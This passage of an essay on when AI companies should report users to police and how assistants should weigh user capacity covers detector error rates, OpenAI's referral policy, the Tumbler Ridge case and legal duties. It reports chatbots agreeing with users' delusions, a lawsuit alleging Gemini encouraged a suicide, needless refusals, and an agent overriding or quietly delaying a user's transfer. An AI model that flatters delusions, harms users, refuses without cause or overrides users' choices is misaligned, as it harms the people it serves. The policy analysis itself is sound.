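- It flags 1,009,890 people in total, so its positive predictive value is 9,900 ÷ 1,009,890, or about 1 percent.

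The detector would wrongly flag about 101 people for every person it rightly flagged. The figures are invented, but they assume more accuracy than the violence risk tools used by courts and hospitals, which wrongly flagged most of the people who stayed peaceful. If ten times as many users were planning violence, still only 9 percent of the flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right in the original example, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless users.

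A flag would still raise the probability that a user was planning violence from one in 100,000 to about one in 100, which could justify a closer look. But 1 percent is far below even the 25 percent used earlier to illustrate "reasonably foreseeable" harm, so the flag could not substitute for a finding of dangerousness.

Repeated screening adds to the errors. If the detector checked everyone each week and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 5 percent of harmless users, or some 50 million people, at least once over a year. The real number would probably be lower, because the detector might flag the same people repeatedly, such as someone writing a crime novel.

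### What human review can and cannot repair

The obvious remedy is to have people check the flags, since they can quickly dismiss a song lyric, a school essay or a scene from a novel. Suppose reviewers dismiss 95 percent of the false alarms and keep 90 percent of the true cases. About 8,900 true cases and 50,000 false ones would remain, raising the share of correct flags from 1 percent to 15 percent. But about five out of six people still flagged would be harmless, and the reviewers would have dismissed nearly 1,000 true cases.

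Reviewing a million flags at ten minutes each would also take about 4,200 people a 40-hour week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to search. Even an accurate warning may be useless if a reviewer reads it three days late.

Adding staff would not help the people whom the detector misses, because their conversations never reach a reviewer. Reviewers also sometimes disagree. When OpenAI had clinicians rate its chatbot's replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. Reviewers who see 99 false alarms for every real case may also start dismissing flags too readily. If the system attaches a fluent explanation to each flag, they may instead defer to the system, a risk that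 Aydogan and colleagues call automation bias.

A transcript is a poor substitute for an interview for assessing capacity, because a reviewer can't explain the decision again or ask what the user meant. Even with transcripts of structured capacity interviews, the senior clinicians in Cairns's study agreed less when they had no summary of the patient's history.

Reviewers therefore help most when they can add information. Rereading the conversation lets them correct the detector's misreadings, but they still won't know what the user left out. A reviewer who reads the threat against the brother-in-law can rule out that the man was quoting a film. Somebody has to question the man or contact people who know him to find out whether he has assaulted anyone before or owns a weapon.

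## The thresholds AI companies apply to users

OpenAI reports a ChatGPT user to the police when its staff see an "imminent and credible" risk that the user will hurt someone else. Other AI companies say less about when they would make such a report, and American law mostly leaves the decision to them. None of the big American chatbot companies seems to have published a test of whether a user has the capacity to make a decision.

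### From a flagged chat to the police

Suppose the man who threatens his brother-in-law tells ChatGPT about it. In a policy statement from April 2026, OpenAI describes what should happen next:

1. Automated systems scan chats for signs of danger or broken rules. They include classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists.
2. If the systems flag the threat, trained staff read it along with the surrounding conversation and look for patterns in the man's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag or pass the case on for closer review.
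3. If he has broken the rules badly enough, OpenAI closes his account and any others he has, and tries to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal.
4. If staff see signs of serious real-world harm, they investigate further and rate the risk using "structured criteria", which OpenAI has not published.
5. If they conclude that there is an imminent and credible risk to someone else, OpenAI tells the police.

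OpenAI tells only the user about most bans for violence, so the man could lose his account without the police hearing about him. The statement mentions contacting the police, parents and a contact chosen by the user, but not the intended victim.

Users who seem likely to hurt only themselves are treated differently. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT directs them to crisis lines, such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans in Britain, and that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, collected AI companies' policies in October 2026 and found nothing from OpenAI that changed this. In England, by contrast, a danger to the person's own health can be enough for detention.

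The rule may be less strict for teenagers. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can't read the chats, but they can get a notice if OpenAI's systems and reviewers detect that the teenager is in acute distress. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) also mentions giving emergency responders the information they need to protect a teenager.

Many users did not know that OpenAI staff might read their chats and report them to the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes users' anger when they learned this from a passage in the middle of OpenAI's August 2025 post, which was mainly about mental health.

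### How the test became looser

By February 2026, OpenAI had relaxed how it applied the "imminent and credible" test. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the change in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers now allow that a user may be planning violence without discussing its "target, means, and timing" in the chat. The April statement says much the same.

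This change is reasonable because few people would tell a chatbot whom they plan to attack, how and when. The Oregon man who threatened to get a gun and kill his mother gave a target and a means but no date. A company that required all three would ignore a user who described buying a rifle and studying the layout of a school but never said which day he would go.

However, the new wording rules out very little. OpenAI says that when a user leaves these details out, there "may still be potential risk" of imminent violence, and a reviewer could say that about almost any disturbing chat. "Credible" is also ambiguous, since it could mean either that the reviewer is sure the man meant the threat or that the man is likely to carry it out. Commitment law treats these as separate questions, and a judge has to answer both.

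### Tumbler Ridge

The letter to the minister followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had been writing about gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police because, according to O'Leary, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

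On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and died by suicide. This is the police account in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). After the police named her, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

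The province sued OpenAI in San Francisco that September. No court has tested its claims. Relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, the province alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled it. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call" could have prevented the killings.

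OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits around the start of September. David Eby, the province's premier, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation.

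The dispute is about the threshold. The system had found the account and people had read the chats, so better detection would not have changed the decision in June 2025. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI "would refer" the same account if it discovered it now, which is a significant concession, although easier to make once everyone knows what happened. OpenAI required an imminent and credible risk before the change and still does, yet the same chats would now lead to the opposite decision, so the published wording does little to settle which accounts OpenAI refers.

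O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which seems to mean before the shooting. If so, the company could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence. The letter does not mention any such review.

It is much less clear whether a phone call would have prevented the attack. The killings came about eight months after the ban, so a police visit would have needed a lasting result, such as removing a gun or getting Van Rootselaar into treatment. OpenAI refused the province's request for the chats, and nobody has made them public, so outsiders can't tell what information the police could have acted on.

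### Two arrests

OpenAI did report a user in Brazil. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, summarises a news report about a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on August 13, 2026, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

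The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If true, this is a serious omission, because the replies might show that he was writing a story or that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to read the surrounding conversation because a message can look different out of context, and the police need that context just as much.

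Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported a Florida woman to the authorities after she wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Automated monitoring had flagged her messages, and staff had reviewed them. Police arrested her in September 2026 on a charge of making written threats. Cheon and colleagues cite a news report in which she says she used Claude as a diary.

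Writing something to a chatbot may not be a threat in the legal sense. Some laws on threats require that the writer sent the words to another person, or at least that someone else could see them. Florida's law on written threats covers messages sent in a way that lets another person view them. A prosecutor could argue that Anthropic's staff were able to read the chat, but then a remark that would have been legal in a paper diary would become a crime because the company monitors its users.

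Anthropic may still have been right to report her. A company can have good reason to warn a sheriff's office about a possible shooting even if the message is not a crime. The police could then visit her and find out whether she had a gun, without charging her for what she wrote.

### More than 200 reports in three months

OpenAI said on October 30, 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It linked to news stories about two cases, including the Brazilian farmer's. His 54 days in custody must have begun around June 20, so his referral came before the period OpenAI counted.

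According to Rijo, the company did not say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It also did not say how many were false alarms, and without that number nobody can tell whether the threshold is too high or too low.

If ChatGPT has at least 800 million weekly users, as OpenAI's 2025 estimates imply, the company reported fewer than about one in every three million, unless the true number of reports was well over 200. Either reviewers reject nearly everything the detectors flag, or the detectors flag much less than they could.

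But it is large compared with the number of times governments ask for chats. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 146 government requests for user content from January to June 2026, and 28 emergency requests. At 200 referrals a quarter, OpenAI would make about 400 in half a year. The periods differ, and a referral might not include a full chat, but OpenAI may now be volunteering users' chats more often than governments ask for them. Governments also made 620 requests for data other than content, so they still ask for information about users more often than OpenAI volunteers it.

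The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, beginning in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing a breakdown of referrals or an error rate.

### What the law requires

The best-known legal duty to prevent a patient's violence comes from California. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. In effect, they had checked whether he was lucid when they needed to know whether he was dangerous. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

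In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if a patient presents a serious danger of violence. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. Under that rule, a therapist would probably have to act if the man threatened his brother-in-law, but might not if he said only that he wanted to hurt somebody.

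*Tarasoff* is about therapists, and no settled rule extends it to AI companies. Cheon and colleagues cite Lior's proposal that courts could sometimes impose a narrow version of the duty on them. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge may test something similar. An AI company has no professional relationship with its users and can't call them in for an interview, but it has their exact words, which reviewers can reread before deciding.

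Federal privacy law permits some disclosures to prevent harm but does not require them. The Stored Communications Act generally bars email and messaging companies from sharing the contents of people's messages. One exception lets a company give them to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, lets health professionals disclose information to prevent a serious and imminent threat. Neither exception requires an identifiable victim.

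Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots is unsettled, since Congress wrote it for messages between people. If it does, its emergency exception limits what companies may disclose voluntarily; otherwise, users depend more on state law and companies' own promises. Federal law is much stricter about child sexual abuse material, which companies must report once they know about it, even if no child is in immediate danger. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026.

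Newer state laws deal with suicide. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Companies that offer one must have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. They must also publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 also requires AI companies to detect suicidal thoughts and point users to crisis services.

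These laws don't require companies to work out how likely the user is to die or whether the user has capacity. This is reasonable because showing a crisis line number to someone who doesn't need it does hardly any harm, so the threshold can be very low. The laws also don't require companies to contact the police or the user's family, where a mistake would do much more harm.

### Eight conditions for reporting a user

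Cheon and colleagues use the term "proactive referral" for a company reporting a private chat to the authorities without being asked. They start from the principle that a company should use chats only to answer the user, so any other use needs a justification. They derive eight conditions for a justified referral from the situations in which American law lets doctors, therapists and email companies break confidentiality. Three of the researchers compared seven of the conditions with 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

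| Condition | Importance | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| The harm is imminent | Required, with narrow exceptions | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| It is apparent which person, place or group is at risk | Required, with narrow exceptions | No company requires it |
| A person decides, based on facts in the chat, and the company has published the factors that matter | Required | OpenAI describes human review of the facts; no company publishes the factors |
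| Reports of self-harm do not go to the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI rules them out |
| The company shares only necessary information and says what kinds | Required | Microsoft comes closest, promising to share "limited information" |
| The state separately controls the use of the chat to punish the user | Recommended | Not assessed, because it is up to governments |
| Users can learn the criteria and procedure in advance, and the company tells them about a referral once the danger has passed | Required in advance, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI describes both criteria and procedure; no company promises to tell users afterwards |

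OpenAI does best because it alone limits referrals to serious or imminent danger, but only if its safety statement overrides its privacy policy. The privacy policy also allows the company to share personal data with governments to protect its property or because of a violation of its terms. Cheon and colleagues give priority to the safety statement because it is more specific, which is sensible, but OpenAI has not said that it does the same.

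The other five companies leave themselves more room.

| Company | What could justify a disclosure | Whose judgement counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | The company's "good-faith belief"; its terms also mention "sole discretion" |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | The company's good-faith belief |
| Meta | A list of situations that includes emergencies, fraud and protecting Meta's property | The company's good-faith belief |
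| Microsoft | An emergency involving death or serious injury, or a crime against Microsoft, its staff or its customers | The company's belief |
| xAI | Protecting anyone's personal safety, or the rights and property of the company and others | Not stated |

Google and xAI don't name the police or the government as recipients. Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote their law enforcement policies for all their products, so they may not have had private chats with an AI in mind. A company with a vague policy may still make careful decisions. For example, Anthropic doesn't promise in its published policies that a person will decide, but its staff reviewed the Florida woman's messages before contacting the authorities.

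The lack of notice afterwards is harder to excuse. Five of the six companies say they normally tell users when a government asks for their data, but none promises to tell them when it volunteers the data. Users can't contest a referral they don't know about, although they can appeal a ban. In Oregon, someone facing commitment gets a lawyer and a hearing within five days. A referral is a much smaller step than commitment, but the farmer lost 54 days of freedom after a referral.

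Cheon and colleagues accept that a strict requirement of imminence would miss some attacks, so they make an exception for users whose chats reveal concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon or scouting a location, even if the target or date is unclear. A person would also have to confirm that the user intends to attack and realistically could. This exception is narrower than OpenAI's current approach, which doesn't mention preparations. It resembles the rule in some commitment cases that a threat must be accompanied by a step towards carrying it out. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether Van Rootselaar's chats would have met the conditions for the exception.

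The researchers acknowledge that the conditions are partly their own proposals, and the agreement among the three evaluators (on 41 of 48 judgements) shows only that they applied the conditions consistently. The condition about limiting information also needs care. The farmer's lawyer complained that investigators got too little of the conversation, and a company trying to protect privacy could easily send too little. Sending the complete exchange about the threat, including the chatbot's replies, would be fairer than sending isolated messages and would still keep the rest of the user's chats private.

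Companies have good reason to keep their detection software secret, because attackers could learn from it what to leave out. This is a weaker reason to withhold the deciding factors, since anyone planning a murder can already guess that naming the victim might attract attention.

### Measures short of the police

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets adult users choose one person for the company to notify if the user may be in danger of self-harm (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The contact must accept the invitation. If an automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in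 with the user. The message doesn't include any of the chat.

This avoids many of the problems with police referrals. The user agreed to it, knows it may be about to happen, and chose a contact who probably knows them far better than a reviewer does. A false alarm leads to an awkward phone call instead of an arrest. But the feature helps only people who set it up beforehand. Because they can remove the contact at any time, it is weaker than a self-binding directive, which is meant to hold even when the person objects. It also covers only self-harm, so it would not have produced a warning about Van Rootselaar's plans to hurt others.

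In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if a user seemed fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that the company may temporarily pause an account after several chats end this way. ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". That rule inconveniences historians and journalists, but it doesn't require judging whether a particular user is dangerous.

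Ending a chat requires a judgement about the user, and it may do harm if that judgement is right, because a user who has been talking about killing someone loses a chance to hear arguments against it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not defined the "warning signs" that will make ChatGPT more cautious in later chats, and that OpenAI says it is still working on how to recognise them reliably.

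OpenAI's age prediction system uses behaviour and other signals to estimate whether someone is under 18, and moves apparent teenagers to a more limited version of ChatGPT. That version gives them less practical information about weapons and security systems, for example, even if they show no violent intent. An adult whom the system misjudges can regain full access by confirming their age through Persona, an outside company. OpenAI has not published how often this happens.

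The age threshold is the closest of OpenAI's published measures to a capacity test, but it isn't very close. It doesn't examine whether the user understands the information or can reason about it, so a thoughtful 17-year-old gets the restricted version while a severely confused 40-year-old does not. It is like the old legal approach to competence, in which a person's status decided many questions at once. Users can at least prove their age.

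### Adults' risky choices

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published guidance on how their models should treat a user's choices. OpenAI says its Model Spec is meant to maximise "helpfulness and user freedom" while minimising harm. Under the 2025 versions, the model should discourage users who seem about to hurt themselves or someone else. But it should only talk to the user about its concerns and suggest help, and never act on its own to prevent the harm. The company's separate monitoring systems and staff can lead to a ban or a police report.

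Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, addresses risky choices more directly. Under the version published in January 2026, if someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to them, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should always offer basic safety information or point to emergency services, whatever the business using it has instructed. The constitution also tells Claude, for now, to more or less rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. In the Florida case, Anthropic's staff made the report.

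Leaning towards autonomy resembles the legal presumption of capacity. An adult can ask about climbing alone or fasting for a week without first showing that they are good at making decisions. But hospitals have a procedure for when there is reason to doubt the presumption, and neither document gives the model one. The constitution tells Claude to consider how vulnerable the people involved are, but not how to find out whether a user understands a danger, believes it applies to them and can weigh it.

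Cheon and colleagues quote referral policies from Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, none of which mentions capacity. The policies concern harm, crime and property, and would apply in the same way to a lucid user and a delusional one. Ignoring capacity is defensible when a user threatens other people, because victims need protection whatever the attacker's state of mind, but it doesn't help when users endanger only themselves.

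Suppose CG, who did not believe he had a tumour, asked a chatbot to help him write a letter refusing surgery. A model that gave priority to autonomy might well help him. It would be right to help C, the Broadmoor patient who refused to have his foot amputated, write a similar letter, because the court found no proof that he lacked capacity. To treat the two men differently, the model would have to detect that CG's letter depended on a false belief about his own body, but it could rarely check this from the chat alone.

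## Whether AI assistants should apply such thresholds

AI assistants include chatbots, which only reply, and agents, which can also send emails or move money for the user. An assistant should ask more questions and proceed more slowly when a request could do the user serious, lasting harm. It should not decide that a user lacks capacity, because it can't examine anyone and can decline to help without deciding this. The strict tests of commitment law matter mainly when a company contacts somebody outside the conversation.

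### What an assistant can do

The table lists eight actions open to an assistant or the company that runs it, roughly from the least to the most intrusive.

| Action | What it takes from the user | Nearest clinical act | Evidence and safeguards it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Nothing | Respecting a capable patient's decision | None, since the assistant presumes capacity |
| Ask questions | A little time | Talking a decision through before consent | A sign that the stakes are high or the request is unclear; the user can skip the questions |
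| Warn | A little attention | Disclosing the risks of a treatment | A real and relevant risk; no repetition once the user has understood |
| Slow down | Time, and perhaps an opportunity | Postponing surgery until a confused patient recovers | Serious harm that is hard to reverse; a short, stated delay |
| Withhold help | The assistant's help | Declining to prescribe a drug | A specific and likely harm; an open refusal with a reason |
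| End the chat | The conversation and any support it gave | Discharging a patient | Evidence that continuing does harm; crisis information and a way back |
| Notify someone | Privacy, and perhaps a relationship | Phoning a relative | Signs of serious danger; human review; ideally the user's consent in advance |
| Report to the police | Privacy, and possibly liberty | Breaking confidentiality to protect a victim | Credible evidence of serious harm to others; human review, published criteria and notice afterwards |

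Which response is worse can depend on the user. Ending a chat with a suicidal person who has confided in no one else could be worse than messaging their sister. Notifying someone the user never chose is much riskier than notifying a contact they named, because a company can't tell a supportive husband from an abusive one.

Actions lower in the table require more evidence mainly because mistakes become harder to undo. A capable user can ignore an unnecessary question but can't undo an unnecessary police visit. Cheon and colleagues also propose that, after a report, prosecutors would need a judge's approval to use a conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself, although they could still use it as evidence of other crimes. The idea comes from an American rule that protects records of addiction treatment.

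### Declining to help

A hospital that overrides a refusal does something to the patient that the patient has forbidden, while an assistant that won't write a letter leaves the user free to write it. Medicine treats overriding a refusal very differently from declining a request. For example, a surgeon who won't remove a healthy kidney doesn't have to show that the patient lacks capacity.

An assistant doesn't have to show that a user lacks capacity or is dangerous before it declines to help. It does need a good reason to think that helping would do harm, and a company can't excuse a needless refusal by calling the user vulnerable. If an assistant had refused to help C, the Broadmoor patient, write to his hospital, the refusal wouldn't have led to an amputation, but it would still have failed him.

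Declining a request becomes more like overriding the user's choice when the user depends on the assistant. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some users consulted Claude before almost everything they did, even asking whether to shower or eat first. Among users whose reliance was moderate or severe, about a quarter had no working support from other people or had rejected it. A refusal takes more from these users than from someone who can ask an accountant or a friend. A refusal would also take more from everyone else if all the large companies trained their assistants to refuse the same request.

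The difference shrinks further when the assistant is an agent. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Dawn that observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days, inferred what motivated them and proposed actions on their behalf. Participants rated proposals based on these inferences as better at meeting their underlying needs than the alternatives. The paper imagines, for example, an agent that protects time for learning in the calendar of a student who has been using AI for coursework.

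This could be very helpful, and a record of several days might show that someone has stopped sleeping when a single chat might not. But the inferences can be wrong. In a separate test, people rated the inferences as deeper than an earlier method's but somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72 on a scale from −3 to 3). An agent that acts on what it thinks a user needs, against what the user asked for, goes further than one that only declines to help.

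Suppose a user tells an agent to move her savings. The agent declines if it says it won't and gives her back control of the transfer, but it overrides her if it puts the money in a locked account for her own good. Quietly delaying the transfer is nearly as bad, because she thinks the money has moved and won't move it herself. An agent that stops should therefore immediately tell the user what it has and hasn't done.

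### The case for intervening

A company sometimes has reason to expect serious harm before anyone else does, and its product may be making that harm more likely. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) compares some chatbot conversations to a psychiatric condition in which two people come to share a delusion. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and chatbots tend to agree with their users. A user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user becomes surer and says more. The chatbot's next reply then builds on everything said so far.

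The researchers tested this with 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, in which one copy of a language model played a worried employee and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This is weak evidence about real patients, because no people took part and the researchers told some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia. But two of the researchers treat patients in British clinics, and report seeing similar patterns in people developing psychosis or mania.

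If they are right, an AI company has more responsibility than a bystander who overhears a threat. But the most obvious remedy is for the chatbot to stop agreeing with delusions, which doesn't require assessing anyone's capacity.

In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) argues that AI companies should have a narrow legal duty to protect or warn, modelled on the one *Tarasoff* gave therapists. Twenty-nine American states now require therapists to protect or warn potential victims, 17 permit it, and four do neither. Lior would start with conversations that a company's automated systems have already flagged as dangerous. The company might have to restrict the account or, in extreme cases, alert the police or an emergency contact. Courts would ask whether the company had acted reasonably once it had enough warning, which is easier than deciding whether a chatbot is a defective product.

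One of Lior's examples is a lawsuit that Jonathan Gavalas's father filed against Google in March 2026. He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, encouraged Jonathan to kill himself so that he and Gemini could "be together". According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. The flags don't show what Google's staff knew, because they may have been automatic labels that nobody read.

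Lior also suggests that the duty would be easier to apply to AI companies than to therapists, because companies owe their users less confidentiality. This argument is less persuasive, because people tell chatbots things they would tell a therapist, and the lack of legal protection for those secrets is a poor reason to disclose them.

Another argument for a legal duty is that companies can abandon voluntary promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) says large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The advocacy group wants Congress to make chatbot companies take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for such harm and publish the results. A company could meet much of this duty by designing a safer product, without judging which of its users are ill.

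### The case against, and some replies

Unlike someone facing commitment, a user whom an assistant treats as manic gets no examination, lawyer or hearing, and may never find out. The assistant may also be doing something the law reserves for professionals. Illinois bars AI systems from making diagnoses without a licensed professional's supervision, according to *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), and *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement with Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) lists a similar law in Nevada. These laws may not apply to an assistant that only becomes more careful, but telling a user that she is manic comes close to diagnosing her.

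Supporters of intervention can reply that nobody needs a hearing before being asked a question. This argument holds for questions, warnings and short delays, but not for reporting someone to the police or closing an account they rely on, so those actions need human review and a way to challenge them.

A related objection is that private companies would be exercising a power that normally belongs to doctors and courts. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that companies decide which conversations to send to the police largely in private and on a huge scale. He found that their criteria, volumes and error rates were almost entirely hidden. OpenAI has since published one quarterly total, but no error rate.

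The reply is that somebody has to decide what to do with an alarming chat once a company has it. A company can avoid that decision by making chats unreadable to itself. In May 2026, Meta launched a mode in WhatsApp in which it can't read users' conversations with its AI. Christakis welcomes the protection but notes that a company can't step in to prevent harm it can't see. This drawback may be smaller than it first appears, because the assistant still processes the words. It could ask questions, warn the user or refuse to help without any employee reading the conversation. Such a system rules out the most intrusive actions in the table but still allows most of the others.

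Liability may also push companies to refuse and report too often, since that may be the cheapest policy while the law is unclear. A company can expect a lawsuit over an attack it failed to report, but is much less likely to face one from a harmless user it reported. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a wrongful death case against OpenAI, and Google and Character.AI's agreement to settle several families' lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. As of October 2025, courts had not decided whether the American law that protects websites from liability for users' posts also covers what an AI writes.

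Lior also worries about the opposite reaction, that companies might stop looking for dangers if they are liable only for those they know about. She expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance, though a company could still look less carefully than it does now. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by holding companies liable for careless reports and careless failures to report. They could also focus on the product. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* recommends laws that limit extreme harms for all users and regulate design features instead of content.

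Requiring chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts is riskier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* warns that language models still miss passive suicidal thoughts, such as wishing to be dead without planning suicide, and that too many false reports could overwhelm the systems that receive them.

Users who fear being reported may stop confiding in chatbots and lose a source of support. Stanford SPIRALS's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* cites a survey in which 24 percent of 2,000 American adults had used language models for mental health purposes. Cheon and colleagues cite research in which people hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they feared coercion. They also cite Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), *AI and Suicide Prevention*, for the point that coercive intervention can deter people from seeking help.

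Cheon and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for a similar effect on chatbot use is only indirect. For example, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. They reply that specific, published criteria should reduce the fear. Someone who knows that suicidal thoughts won't be reported to the police can discuss them more freely, but only if they have read the policy and believe it.

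Thresholds could also discriminate against people with psychiatric diagnoses. If an assistant remembers that a user has bipolar disorder, it might question every large purchase she makes while helping everyone else without comment. A diagnosis may be real evidence of risk, but most of the hospital patients with schizophrenia in the MacArthur study did adequately on any given measure, and people using a chatbot at home are probably less ill on average. It would be fairer to respond to what the user says now. Anybody who hasn't slept for three nights and wants to give away their savings should get the same questions, with or without a diagnosis. If the user asks the assistant to watch for signs of her illness, using her history is no longer discrimination.

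### A resignation and a bank transfer

Suppose a woman writes to an AI assistant at four in the morning. She says she has barely slept since Sunday, has never thought so clearly, and yesterday had an idea for a business that can't fail. She wants a resignation letter to send immediately and help moving all her savings into the business before breakfast.

She may be manic, or she may be an excited entrepreneur with a new baby. On the sliding scale, a risk this large would raise the level of ability she needs. The assistant would then have to decide whether she falls below a threshold it cannot measure. It might also have to conclude that she has enough capacity to keep her job but not to leave it, the asymmetry that makes the scale unattractive in hospitals.

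Pugh's advice to gather more evidence when more is at stake transfers better. The assistant has three main options.

The assistant could defer to her by writing the letter and explaining the transfer. This respects the presumption of capacity and is right if she has thought the decision through. But if she is manic, the assistant would be helping her do something she may regret for years, faster than she could alone.

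It could **ask questions that support the four abilities**:

- For understanding: how much notice must she give, and could she get the money back if the business failed?
- For appreciation: has she felt like this before, and what happened afterwards?
- For reasoning: what would she gain by doing this tonight instead of on Friday?
- For expressing a choice: would she like to look at the letter again after she has slept?

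The questions are meant to help her decide, and they would help the entrepreneur too. The assistant shouldn't mark her answers, because she might answer all four questions well even if she is manic. The assistant could draft the letter now and suggest sending it on Friday. That delay may matter more than her answers, because mania can become more obvious within days and an ordinary burst of enthusiasm may pass. The assistant could also help her work out how much money she needs to live on before she invests the rest.

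The assistant could also **withhold help**, but she could still open her bank's app or try another chatbot, and the assistant would lose the chance to ask about her sleep. A refusal might also confirm her belief that nobody else understands the idea.

The earlier cut-off formula compared only two options, but a third is easy to add. Suppose that resigning and moving the money while she lacks capacity would cause her a loss of 100 units. She is certain to go ahead if the assistant helps at once, 60 percent likely to if it asks questions and slows down, and 50 percent likely to if it refuses. If she has capacity, the irritation of being questioned is a loss of 1 unit, and a refusal is a loss of 10. The table gives the expected loss for three probabilities that she lacks capacity.

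| | 1% | 10% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help at once | 1.0 | 10.0 | 60.0 |
| Ask and slow down | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.4 |
| Withhold help | 10.4 | 14.0 | 34.0 |

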